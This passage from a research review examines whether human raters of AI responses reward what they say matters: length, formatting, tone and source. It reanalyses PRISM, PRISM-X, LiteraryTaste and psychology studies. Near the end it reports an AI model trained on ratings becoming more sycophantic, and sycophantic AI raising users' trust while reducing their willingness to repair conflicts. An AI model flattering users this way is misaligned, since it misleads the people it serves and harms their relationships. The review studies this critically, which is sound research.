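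Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to split the effect of length in a similar way, but used a version of GPT-4 as the judge instead of a person. They propose that the quality of a response, as the judge sees it, has two parts. The first, desirability, covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and does not depend on length. The second, "information mass", is the amount of information in the response given the request, measured by conditional entropy, and it grows with length.

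Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write ordinary answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a standard test set, and then altered versions. GPT-4 then compared the altered versions with the originals. An equally good version would win 50% of the time. A version that repeated the original answer three times, adding length but no information, won less than half the time. A version full of broad, unrelated detail also lost clearly. When they told GPT-4 to give more or less detail, without requesting anything undesirable, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones and the ordinary ones beat the concise ones. They conclude that length affects GPT-4's judgments mainly by adding information.

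The result makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply rewards word count. It is weaker evidence that length has no direct effect, because saying everything three times is itself a fault, as Hu and colleagues recognise, and could outweigh a mild preference for length. Detailed and concise answers differ in both length and information, so comparing them measures the total effect. Conditional entropy is also only a rough measure of completeness, since an irrelevant fact can add information without helping the user.

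People may not judge in the same way, either. In one of the paper's examples, about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 voted for the long answer and people voted for the short one. To find out whether a human rater prefers longer answers for their content, a researcher would have to show that rater the four versions.

### Finding features nobody thought to ask about

All of this requires a list of features to test. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method for building this list from the ratings data.

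An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. For every pair of responses, the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a few components. It uses about four of its 32 components per pair, because the researchers assume that two answers to the same request usually differ in only a few ways.

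The components have no names at this stage. In the second step, the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs in which one component is especially strong and ask it to describe what distinguishes the responses. A typical description would be "uses emojis". A smaller model then marks, for each of 300 other pairs, which response fits the description better. The researchers keep a description only if these marks correlate significantly with the component's values.

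In the third step, they estimate each feature's weight with the logistic formula, holding the difference in word count fixed. They report each weight as the change in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has the feature and the other response does not.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. In LMArena, visitors to a public website vote between answers from different models. Community Alignment and PRISM contain conversations about values that their participants started. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF were built to train models to be helpful and harmless. The Reddit data compare users' comments by upvotes, and the last dataset is a mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because correctness may dominate the choice and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The table gives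 some of the largest effects they found.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in predicted win rate (percentage points, length held fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly with practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
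| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |

Different groups of raters weigh features differently. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. One group's verdict on humour would therefore be a poor standard for judging another group's ratings.

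Movva and colleagues tested how much the features explain by using them to predict choices and comparing the result with a reward model's. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. With roughly four features per pair, they achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%, so most of what a reward model can learn from those raters remains unidentified. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to read pairs and propose principles that explain the choices. Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from each method on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 were significant predictors, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the LMArena voters' liking for headings and lists.

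Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In a sample of 5,000, a language model judged that 60.4% mentioned at least one of the four features active in the pair, while 33.3% mentioned at least one of four random inactive features. So the raters' reported influences overlap with the weights. The check was lenient, though, because an explanation counted as a match if it mentioned the feature at all, even if the rater liked what the weight suggested she disliked.

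The penalty for sustainability is a good example of an unexpected proxy. Movva and colleagues think the annotators were rejecting answers that had strayed from the request. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and was told to put sustainability first and consider renting. Another wanted help building a website and got advice on renewable-powered hosting. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as being at the political centre or on the left. If the penalty was really for irrelevance, an annotator who says that concern for the environment should not count against an answer may be consistent, as long as she also thinks that relevance should count. A reward model trained on her choices might still learn to mark down sustainability where the user had asked about it.

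Movva and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't be sure their features cause the choices, and they hold only word count fixed when they estimate a feature's weight. Their method is therefore more useful for choosing what to ask raters about than for establishing a mismatch. A researcher could ask raters which of the listed features should count, then write edited pairs for the ones they reject. The method won't find a feature on which the responses never differ, because raters' choices can't reveal a preference between options they were never offered.

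The researchers also didn't ask the raters for verdicts. They call many of the LMArena votes "misaligned" because voters often chose a harmful answer over a refusal. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest cases, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. But they judged the votes by their own standard. The voters might have agreed on reflection, or they might have said that a chatbot should do as it is told.

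### How many ratings does a test need?

Researchers often conclude that a judge ignores a feature if its weight doesn't differ significantly from zero. Beckstead shows why this is a mistake, using a textbook example in which someone judged 30 cases with six features. One feature had a weight of 0.267 and a standard error of 0.146, which is not significant. But if the true weight were exactly 0.267, a study of this size would have detected it only about 42% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.57, so the judge may have ignored the feature or given it twice the estimated weight. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would take a little over 60 cases.

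The number of cases can change how many features a judge appears to use. In a study by Phelps and Shanteau, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of young sows. They appeared to use an average of 10.1 of 11 features when each made 128 judgments, but only 0.9 when each made 16 judgments based on photographs. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to how the features were correlated in real animals. Beckstead recalculated how strongly each feature was related to the judgments and found that many of these relationships were stronger in the smaller set. Estimates from 16 judgments are very rough, but they give no reason to think that the experts had stopped looking at ten features.

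Both kinds of verdict are less reliable when the sample is small. A rater who says that length should not count will appear to keep her rule, because the test can't detect her breaking it. A rater who says that accuracy should count will appear to neglect it. Beckstead notes that studies of self-insight regularly find people claiming to use more features than the regression shows they use, and that many of those studies counted a feature as used only if its weight was significant.

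The standard error of a weight depends on more than the number of ratings:

SE(b) = (s_Y / s_X) × √[(1 − R²_Y) / ((1 − R²_X)(m − k − 1))]

Here m is the number of ratings, k is the number of features, and s_Y and s_X are the standard deviations of the ratings and of the feature. R²_Y is the share of the variation in the ratings that all the features explain, and R²_X is the share of the variation in this feature that the other features explain. The higher R²_X is, the more ratings are needed to separate the feature's weight from the weights of its proxies. If length and completeness have a correlation of 0.8, then R²_X is at least 0.64, and estimating the weight on length with the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many ratings as it would if the two were unrelated.

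Edited pairs avoid that problem, but they can still require hundreds of ratings. By a standard calculation, if a rater picks the padded answer 75% of the time, about 30 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting her preference. If she picks it 60% of the time, the researcher needs nearly 200 pairs, and at 55% close to 800. Showing that a rater keeps her rule is harder than showing that she breaks it. The researcher has to state in advance how large a preference would be tolerable, then collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger. A rater who splits 100 pairs evenly could still have a true rate of 60% for padded answers. Narrowing the range to between 45% and 55% takes about 400 pairs.

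Ratings are also noisy. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, the company's account of its own study of more than 100,000 human comparisons, puts the ceiling on predicting preferences at 66%. Few raters judge enough responses to overcome that much noise when each person is analyzed separately. Of the seven datasets Movva and colleagues studied, only Community Alignment had enough ratings per annotator to analyze individuals, and even it had too few to estimate many weights for each person at once.

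The usual remedy is to pool all the raters' ratings, or to start from the pooled weight and adjust it for each person as far as her own ratings allow. Pooling is easy, but each verdict comes from one rater, whose preferences may differ from the group's. The Community Alignment annotators as a group strongly preferred lists to prose, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them leaned towards prose. If one of that 18% says that formatting should not count, the pooled weight would wrongly imply that her ratings conflict with her verdict by favouring lists, when they actually conflict with it by favouring prose.

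## Do people reward the features in AI responses that they say matter?

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, records what people said matters in AI responses and how the same people rated such responses. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries. Before chatting with any AI system, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the importance of attributes such as factuality and safety. They also described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave.

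They then held a median of six conversations, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening request of each conversation. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. After each conversation, they rated their favourite opening answer on seven attributes, said how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it, and commented in their own words.

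The reasons record reported influence and the ratings allow a researcher to estimate captured weights, but PRISM has no relevance verdicts.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the dataset in a working paper of October 2026. They wrote a plan before estimating their main models but did not register it publicly. They later added several analyses, including some of participants' comments and of differences between individuals, and labelled them exploratory.

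### Which features went with higher ratings

Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for survey items, and the other five had no matching item. The table gives each feature's weight, in rating points per standard deviation of the feature among answers to the same request. The last column shows how much that weight rose or fell when a participant gave the matching item a higher priority.

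| Feature of the text | Matching survey item | Weight | Change in weight with higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 | – |
| Similarity in meaning to the request | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 | +0.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 | – |
| Lists, headings and bold type | None | +1.93 | – |
| Absence of defects such as cut-off sentences | Well written and coherent | +1.58 | +0.13 |
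| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Reflects my values | +0.83 | +0.02 |
| Phrases such as "on the other hand" | Covers multiple viewpoints | +0.65 | +0.10 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factual and informative | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Positive sentiment | None | +0.19 | – |
| Praise and validation, such as "great question" | None | +0.09 | – |
| Variety of vocabulary | Creative and inspiring | −0.07 | −0.24 |
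| Phrases of caution, such as "be careful" | Safe | +0.05 | +0.20 |

Length had the largest weight by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues measured it on a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 30 to 60 words counts as much as one from 60 to 120. Still, length explained only a small part of the differences in ratings. A participant's highest and lowest scores in a conversation were typically 52 points apart, and all twelve features, together with the model's identity and the answer's position on the screen, explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings of answers to the same request.

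The weight of 5.56 points on length is poor evidence that people like padding, because the answers were short. PRISM's researchers had told the models to keep their answers under 50 words, and the median answer in the analysis had 57. A participant who preferred the longer of two such answers may have been choosing a full paragraph over two sentences. In their comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for something longer or more detailed, while 7% asked for something shorter. We can also infer little from the weight about how people would rate answers of 300 and 600 words.

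Praise and positive sentiment had almost no weight, but *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that tone may matter more to raters than this suggests. In September 2025, the researchers brought back 530 of the PRISM participants to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified version of Llama, Meta's open model. The researchers had trained a second version on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and a third that also learned from each participant's own ratings. The fourth had a description of the participant in its instructions.

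All four models answered the same opening request, and the participant picked a favourite. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being picked by 1.57. After full conversations, participants rated each model from 0 to 100. A language model separately scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy, which it judged by excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement. With length and the other traits held constant, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. The corresponding increase for being specific to the user's situation was 4.88 points.

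Tone could matter in PRISM-X but seem not to matter in Chen and colleagues' analysis for at least two reasons. Counting phrases such as "great question" would miss an answer that agrees with everything a user believes but contains no such phrase. Chen and colleagues also analysed opening answers, while Kirk and colleagues scored whole conversations, which give a system more opportunities to agree. Neither analysis shows that participants rewarded flattery itself. A system that agrees with the user may also be friendlier or better at understanding what the user wants, and the language model that scored the traits may not have separated these qualities cleanly.

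The two models trained on PRISM ratings wrote longer opening answers than the unmodified model, about 355 characters compared with 306, and the language model scored trained models half a point higher on sycophancy than the others. Training on the ratings people gave in 2023 thus made the models write more and agree more, and the same people preferred those models two years later.

### Why the same priorities can seem to matter or not

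Most participants rated most attributes as important. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 out of 100, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8. Only "reflects my values" was much lower, at 54.2. Chen and colleagues therefore used relative priorities, which measure how far a participant rated an attribute above or below the average of their own seven ratings. Someone who gave creativity 60 and everything else 90 has a low priority for creativity, even though 60 is above the middle of the scale. This analysis excluded the 33 participants who gave all seven attributes the same score.

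If priorities guide ratings, people who prioritize safety should, for example, give more weight to caution phrases, and people who prioritize creativity should give more weight to a varied vocabulary. There was little sign of this. For each standard deviation of higher priority, the weight on the matching text feature rose by an average of 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.25, so the true average could be zero and is unlikely to be large. The most promising exception was helpfulness. People who cared more about it gave more weight to an answer's similarity to the request, but this result remained significant after correction for multiple tests only when Chen and colleagues used the raw importance scores.

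These results don't establish that people fail to reward what they claim to value, because most of the measures were poor. A count of caution phrases is a crude measure of safety, since a harmless recipe contains none and a dangerous answer could include several. A participant could therefore reward safety consistently without this analysis detecting it. Chen and colleagues checked their seven measures against participants' own ratings of their favourite answers, and most matched poorly. Caution phrases were practically unrelated to perceived safety, as were numbers and capitalised words to perceived factuality.

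Chen and colleagues then measured the attributes another way, by averaging what other participants had said about the answers of each of the 21 models. This gave every model a score for factuality, creativity and each of the other attributes. To avoid circularity, they computed the scores from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also removed the part of each rater's perceptions that her own priorities predicted, in case people who value safety, for example, tend to see more of it.

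With these scores, people's stated priorities were related to their ratings. Someone who put fluency high on her list tended to give relatively higher ratings to models whose answers other people found fluent. The average coefficient was 0.93, with a standard error of 0.23, compared with 0.08 for the text features when Chen and colleagues estimated them in the same way. The link depended on matching each priority with its own attribute. When Chen and colleagues deliberately mismatched them, for example by pairing a priority for safety with a score for another attribute, the average coefficient fell to −0.06.

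This suggests that people's statements about AI responses mean something, but the scores have their own weakness. They are for models, not individual answers, and a model that did well on one attribute usually did well on all of them (the average correlation between attributes was 0.92). After Chen and colleagues removed this general quality, the coefficient fell to 0.29, which was still clearly above zero.

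They discuss four explanations for why priorities and ratings correspond so weakly, or only under some measures.

- People may lack insight into what drives their ratings. If this were the whole explanation, the correspondence should have stayed weak when the measures came closer to what people perceive, and it became stronger.
- The researcher's measures may not match what people mean by the words on the survey. The poor performance of the text features supports this.
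- The scores for whole models may do better because of how Chen and colleagues built them. An average over many raters is less noisy than a count of phrases in one answer, and participants described only their favourite answers, so the scores reflect a selected sample.
- What people reward may depend on the request, which one general priority can't express. The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of extra length in the request itself, and it also varied with the subject.

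The explanations can all be partly true, and the data can't show how much each contributes. Mismatched measures seem the best supported, because the text features failed an independent check. But the model scores are both a good measure of perception and less noisy, and either property alone would have produced a stronger correspondence. Lack of insight is hard to assess because PRISM participants never said whether they thought length affected their ratings, so a large weight on length doesn't show that they were unaware of its effect.

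Length may also affect what raters perceive. Participants saw their favourite answers as more factual, and as covering more viewpoints, when those answers were longer than the alternatives. These associations were modest, at about 0.09 on a scale where 1 would be a very strong link, but no other text feature had a stronger one with either perception. Someone who says she values factual answers might choose the answer that seems most factual to her and, in doing so, favour a longer one. Her choice would match her stated priority, but whether it was a mistake would depend on whether the longer answer really contained more facts, and nobody independently checked the answers' accuracy.

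The same problem affects the reasons participants gave. Participants who said they chose an answer because it was factual also tended to rate it as factual, with a standardised association of 0.55. The association between their reasons and the matching text features was only 0.03. People's reasons therefore reflect how an answer seemed to them much more than the measurable features that may have produced that impression. However, participants gave their reasons and ratings at the same time, after choosing an answer, so some of the agreement between the two may come from similar wording or from a wish to justify the choice.

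### What people said about length unprompted

Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect comments about length, such as "too wordy" or "needs more detail", and compared each participant's comments with how much that participant rewarded length.

People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. Chen and colleagues used comments from a participant's other conversations, so that a comment couldn't be a reaction to the answers just rated. They estimated that someone who asked for shorter answers after one of five other conversations would give length about 1.2 points less weight than someone who made no request about length. The relationship also held when they used only earlier conversations, so it can't have arisen because people rated the answers first and then described their ratings.

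Once the analysis included the comments, people's relative priorities for the seven attributes added no detectable information about how much weight they gave to length. A researcher therefore learns more about how someone treats length from a remark about length than from sliders about helpfulness and safety. This fits the idea that specific questions will do better than general ones, but the evidence comes from a small number of comments. An independent coder agreed with about three quarters of the requests that the rules detected. The rules found only about a fifth of the requests that the coder would have counted, and they were especially likely to miss indirect ones.

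Oddly, comments about the same conversation had no detectable relationship with the weight on length in that conversation. A single conversation has at most four answers, which may be too few to estimate a weight. Or perhaps a participant who complains that all the answers are too long has no short one to reward.

Asking for shorter answers is also different from saying that length should not count. Someone who asks for them may think that length should affect her approval a great deal, with shorter answers rated higher. So we can't tell from these comments how many people who say length should not count would still reward it.

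### How much does it help to know the person?

Participants differed in how much they rewarded length, and the differences were fairly large compared with the average. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings vary, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If individual weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants tend to prefer the shorter answer.

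PRISM has too few ratings per person to identify differences in how people weight features. The 1,396 participants in the analysis rated about 21 opening answers each. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.02). Simulations showed that, with so little data, correlations would be nearly as low even if the differences were real and stable. The reasons people gave were quite consistent between the two halves, but that doesn't make them more accurate, since a person can give the same mistaken explanation every time.

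Chen and colleagues also tested whether information about a person helps predict which of two answers that person will rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. Adding personal information improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 770. The person's comments about length and formatting in other conversations produced this gain, and so did their past liking for particular models, though the second gain could have been due to chance. Adding the importance sliders combined with the text features made predictions slightly worse. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

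These numbers are discouraging for personalisation, but they are weaker evidence about whether people's statements are true. If nearly everyone cares about helpfulness, knowing that a particular person does will not help to distinguish her choices from anyone else's. Likewise, if all raters said that length should not count, their answers could not be used to predict how their choices differ, but a positive weight on length would still mean that many of them were violating their own standard.

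Kirk and colleagues tested newer models and found a similarly small benefit from personal information. Participants preferred the opening answer from the model trained on their own ratings in 31.8% of trials, compared with 28.5% for the model trained on pooled ratings, 22.0% for the unmodified model and 17.7% for the model given a written description of the participant. After the full conversations, participants' ratings of the two trained models differed by only 1.46 points out of 100.

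The poor result for the written description is weak evidence that telling a system what someone wants makes its answers worse. For about half the participants, the description contained only demographic facts. For the others, it also summarised what they had said they wanted and how they had rated answers in 2023. Answers written using the description were also the shortest, averaging 262 characters, and this accounted for much of the penalty. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did little to refine the instructions, so stronger systems might make better use of such descriptions.

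When Kirk and colleagues showed participants in 2025 the descriptions they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, and the edits that 47% chose to make were mostly small. It is easy to agree with something one has written oneself, so this is weaker evidence of stability than if participants had written new descriptions without seeing the old ones. Their judgments of the answers were also somewhat inconsistent. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one in only 69% of trials, so no account of a person's preferences could have predicted both judgments perfectly.

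More judgments per person should show more clearly whether people reward the features they say matter. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 choices from each of 60 readers. The readers first answered 34 questions about their habits and tastes, including how much they valued rich characters, skilful language or a surprising plot. They then chose between pairs of passages of about 150 words, taken from old novels, modern fiction, poems, an internet writing forum and language models.

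Readers agreed only slightly about which passages were better. A language model fine-tuned on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's remaining choices with 75.8% accuracy, while the best prediction of the majority's preference reached 67.7%. Chung and colleagues then added the survey answers to models trained on many readers' choices. The answers contained some relevant information, but these models did not necessarily outperform one trained only on a single reader's choices.

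The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of learning from one reader. Chung and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result, and each test had at most ten choices. Someone who guessed at random and kept the best of ten independent attempts at ten choices would score about 74% on average. Successive rounds of training are far from independent, so the inflation must be smaller than this, but it could still be considerable. The models that used survey answers had much larger test sets, so luck affects their scores less. The low agreement between readers doesn't depend on any of this and is still good evidence that tastes differ.

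The survey questions were also only distantly related to the choices people made. Valuing rich characters doesn't help someone much in choosing between two 150-word passages if neither has room to develop a character. PRISM had much the same problem, since people stated priorities about safety and the researchers counted phrases.

### When people say they rely on a source less than they do

PRISM participants didn't know which model had written an answer, so the PRISM data can't show how a named source affects approval. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar question in online shopping, where Amazon shows AI-written summaries of customer reviews. Participants rated products rather than AI responses, but the study compares how they ranked their sources with how much each source influenced them.

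Each of 278 participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each one, they first read the seller's description and rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. They then read either an AI summary or four customer reviews and answered again, then read the other and answered a third time. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative, so the two sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. They measured a source's influence as how far a participant's answer moved in the direction of the source's message right after the participant read it.

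After each product, participants ranked the description, summary and reviews by how helpful they had been. They strongly favoured the reviews, which had an average rank of 1.33, and one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." The summary came last, with an average rank of 2.36.

In 67% of cases, participants' ranking of the reviews and the summary matched how much each had influenced their intention to buy. In 28% they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and in only 5% they made the opposite error. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries affect them. They had not planned this analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

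Part of the 28% may have a less damning explanation. A summary changed participants' feelings about a product by about 0.9 of a point when they read it before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. Suppose someone reads a negative summary and lowers her rating from four to two, then reads four negative reviews and leaves it at two. By the researchers' measure, the summary had all the influence and the reviews had none. But she may have left her rating at two because the reviews confirmed it, and might have raised it if they had been positive. She could then reasonably call the reviews the most helpful source. Participants did revise their ratings more when the reviews contradicted what they had read before.

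The 67% match is also not very impressive, because most participants ranked the reviews above the summary every time and would sometimes have been right by chance. A separate analysis found modest correlations, between 0.22 and 0.25, between how highly participants ranked a source and how much it had influenced them. They seem to have had a rough idea of what influenced them.

The study also can't isolate the effect of labeling the source. The summary covered the product's main features in a single paragraph, while the reviews were personal stories about faulty shutters and late refunds. Participants may have responded to these differences rather than to the fact that an AI system wrote one of the texts.

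### The question that these studies leave out

None of the four research teams asked people whether length, tone or source should influence their ratings and then tested whether that feature influenced the same people's ratings. PRISM participants said what was important to them, readers in LiteraryTaste described their tastes, and the shoppers said which source had been helpful. These answers don't rule out any feature as a legitimate influence. A shopper who ranks an AI summary last for helpfulness may still think it proper to consider it, so she doesn't violate her own standards if it influences her more than the reviews do.

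The large weight on length in PRISM therefore does not by itself show a mismatch between what participants think should matter and what they reward. There would be a mismatch for participants who had said that a longer answer deserves no extra credit, but some might have said that 50-word answers were too short and that anything longer was an improvement.

Chen and colleagues recommend asking directly about length and other observable features. They also propose an experiment that would first ask participants for their preferences about general attributes and concrete features, then vary both across similar requests. To test judgments of relevance, the researcher would also have to ask participants which features should influence their approval.

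LiteraryTaste shows that paid readers will make 100 choices each, about five times the number of opening answers that the average PRISM participant judged. With pairs that differed only in length, 100 choices would be enough to detect a strong preference in one person, but not a slight one. A researcher could then compare people who say length should count with people who say it should not. If the second group favours longer answers less, their stated views have some bearing on how they rate. If they still choose the longer answer more than half the time, they are also breaking their own rule.

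## Why do ratings depart from what raters say should count?

A rater who says that length should not count, but keeps choosing the longer answer, may not know that length influences her. Or the longer answer may seem more accurate to her, so she believes she is rewarding accuracy. She may notice that length influences her but misjudge how much to correct for it. Or she may never have held the rule, and stated it because it sounded sensible. A researcher who had only her stated rule and her ratings could not tell these explanations apart.

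### Do raters know what sways them?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a filmed interview with a psychology instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. Half saw him act friendly and enthusiastic about class discussion. The other half saw him act cold and say that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Students who saw the warm version liked him much more, rating him 5.48 on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 for the cold version. Most of them also found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. About half of the warm group found his accent irritating, compared with the overwhelming majority of the cold group. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone affects judgments of their particular traits.

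Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the students whether their liking for the instructor had affected these ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these had made them like him less, which seems to get cause and effect backwards. Another 34 students watched the films without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both versions, so his face and gestures probably don't explain the difference. The silent films can't rule out that his accent was harsher when he was acting cold.

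In one experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked. In another experiment, people made the opposite mistake. Of the students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had no detectable effect.

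Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by judging whether something is a plausible cause. Noise is a plausible reason for disliking a film, but position is not a plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings. A study using a novel supports this explanation. Readers who had seen a particular passage said it had made the extract more moving, and readers who had not seen it predicted almost the same effect. The passage made no detectable difference, so the readers who had seen it were no more accurate than those who had not.

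These experiments were small, and each shopper chose only once, so no shopper could have noticed a pattern that appears only across many people. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

*Choice blindness* experiments raise a similar doubt about explanations. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes how participants choose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes shows them the rejected face as if they had chosen it. They may then explain why they found that face more attractive. A rater's fluent explanation of her choice is therefore weak evidence of what produced it.

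Research on policy capturing is mixed on how well people know which features drive their judgments. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*, concluded that judges overestimate the importance of minor features and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. Reilly and Doherty (1989), in *A Note on the Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Research*, were more optimistic, because many of their participants could pick out their own weights from among other people's, so people may be able to recognise their weights even if they can't state them.

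More recent work finds that people can also state the weights behind their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between each participant's reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another with different pairs of homes. For choices between films, it was 0.57. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

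Participants might have worked out their weights by remembering what they had chosen. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for estimating the weights accurately. The participants still did better than the strangers, by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They also did much better than 147 decision scientists had expected. The scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes, and only three predicted 0.80.

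Morris and colleagues think studies from the 1970s and 1980s misjudged people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone decides by adding up weighted attributes. Only 40% of their participants did so, while the others used shortcuts such as deciding on one attribute alone. Participants were worse at describing these shortcuts than at reporting weights. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

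These findings are compatible with those of Nisbett and Wilson. The renters saw every attribute listed in a table and were told to pay attention to how they chose, whereas nobody drew the shoppers' attention to position. Morris and colleagues suspect that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when it is presented less explicitly. If so, raters may know fairly well how much weight they give to accuracy, which they set out to judge, but much less about the effect of length or a confident tone. The correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 probably overstate how well raters know the influence of those two features.

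People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured reasoning ability, attention and people's own sense of their insight, but none reliably predicted accuracy, so a researcher can't easily select raters who know themselves well.

Poor self-knowledge also can't fully explain a mismatch. It explains why a rater keeps rewarding length, but not why length appealed to her in the first place.

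### When a feature changes what the rater perceives

A rater can apply her own standards faithfully and still reward a feature she has ruled out, if that feature changes how she perceives something she thinks should count. The cold instructor's accent may really have sounded worse to the students who saw him, rather than being something they decided to mark down.

Hosking et al. found something similar with confident answers. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Paid annotators marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The annotators missed more errors in assertive answers. They also marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers noted that cautious answers tended to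 be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers admit that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased, and the models date from 2023. But if errors in newer models' answers are harder to spot, annotators may rely on tone even more. Another test suggests that features other than tone can also affect perceived accuracy. Annotators found more factual errors in answers that had been written for a different request, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking et al. suspect that annotators formed a poor first impression and then expected to find mistakes.

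Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one sounds confident and therefore seems one point more accurate to the rater. She gives tone itself no weight. As in the earlier example, each point of accuracy she perceives adds 0.8 to the log-odds of her choosing an answer, so she'll choose the confident answer 69% of the time. A researcher who uses experts' accuracy scores will find that the confident tone adds 0.8 to the log-odds and report a mismatch. The mismatch would surprise the rater, who thinks accuracy decided all her choices.

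Flattery may work the same way. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was not sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

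In their written reflections, participants called both versions of the model objective or unbiased about equally often, in 7% or 8% of reflections. Someone who sincerely believes that flattery should earn no credit can't apply that rule to a reply that seems impartial to her. This evidence is limited, because more than 90% of the reflections didn't describe the model as objective or unbiased. Some participants may also have been right about their conflicts, so agreeing with them was not necessarily flattery. But Cheng and colleagues found the same 9% difference in quality ratings in a separate experiment, in which 804 people read about hypothetical disputes where online readers had judged the user to be in the wrong.

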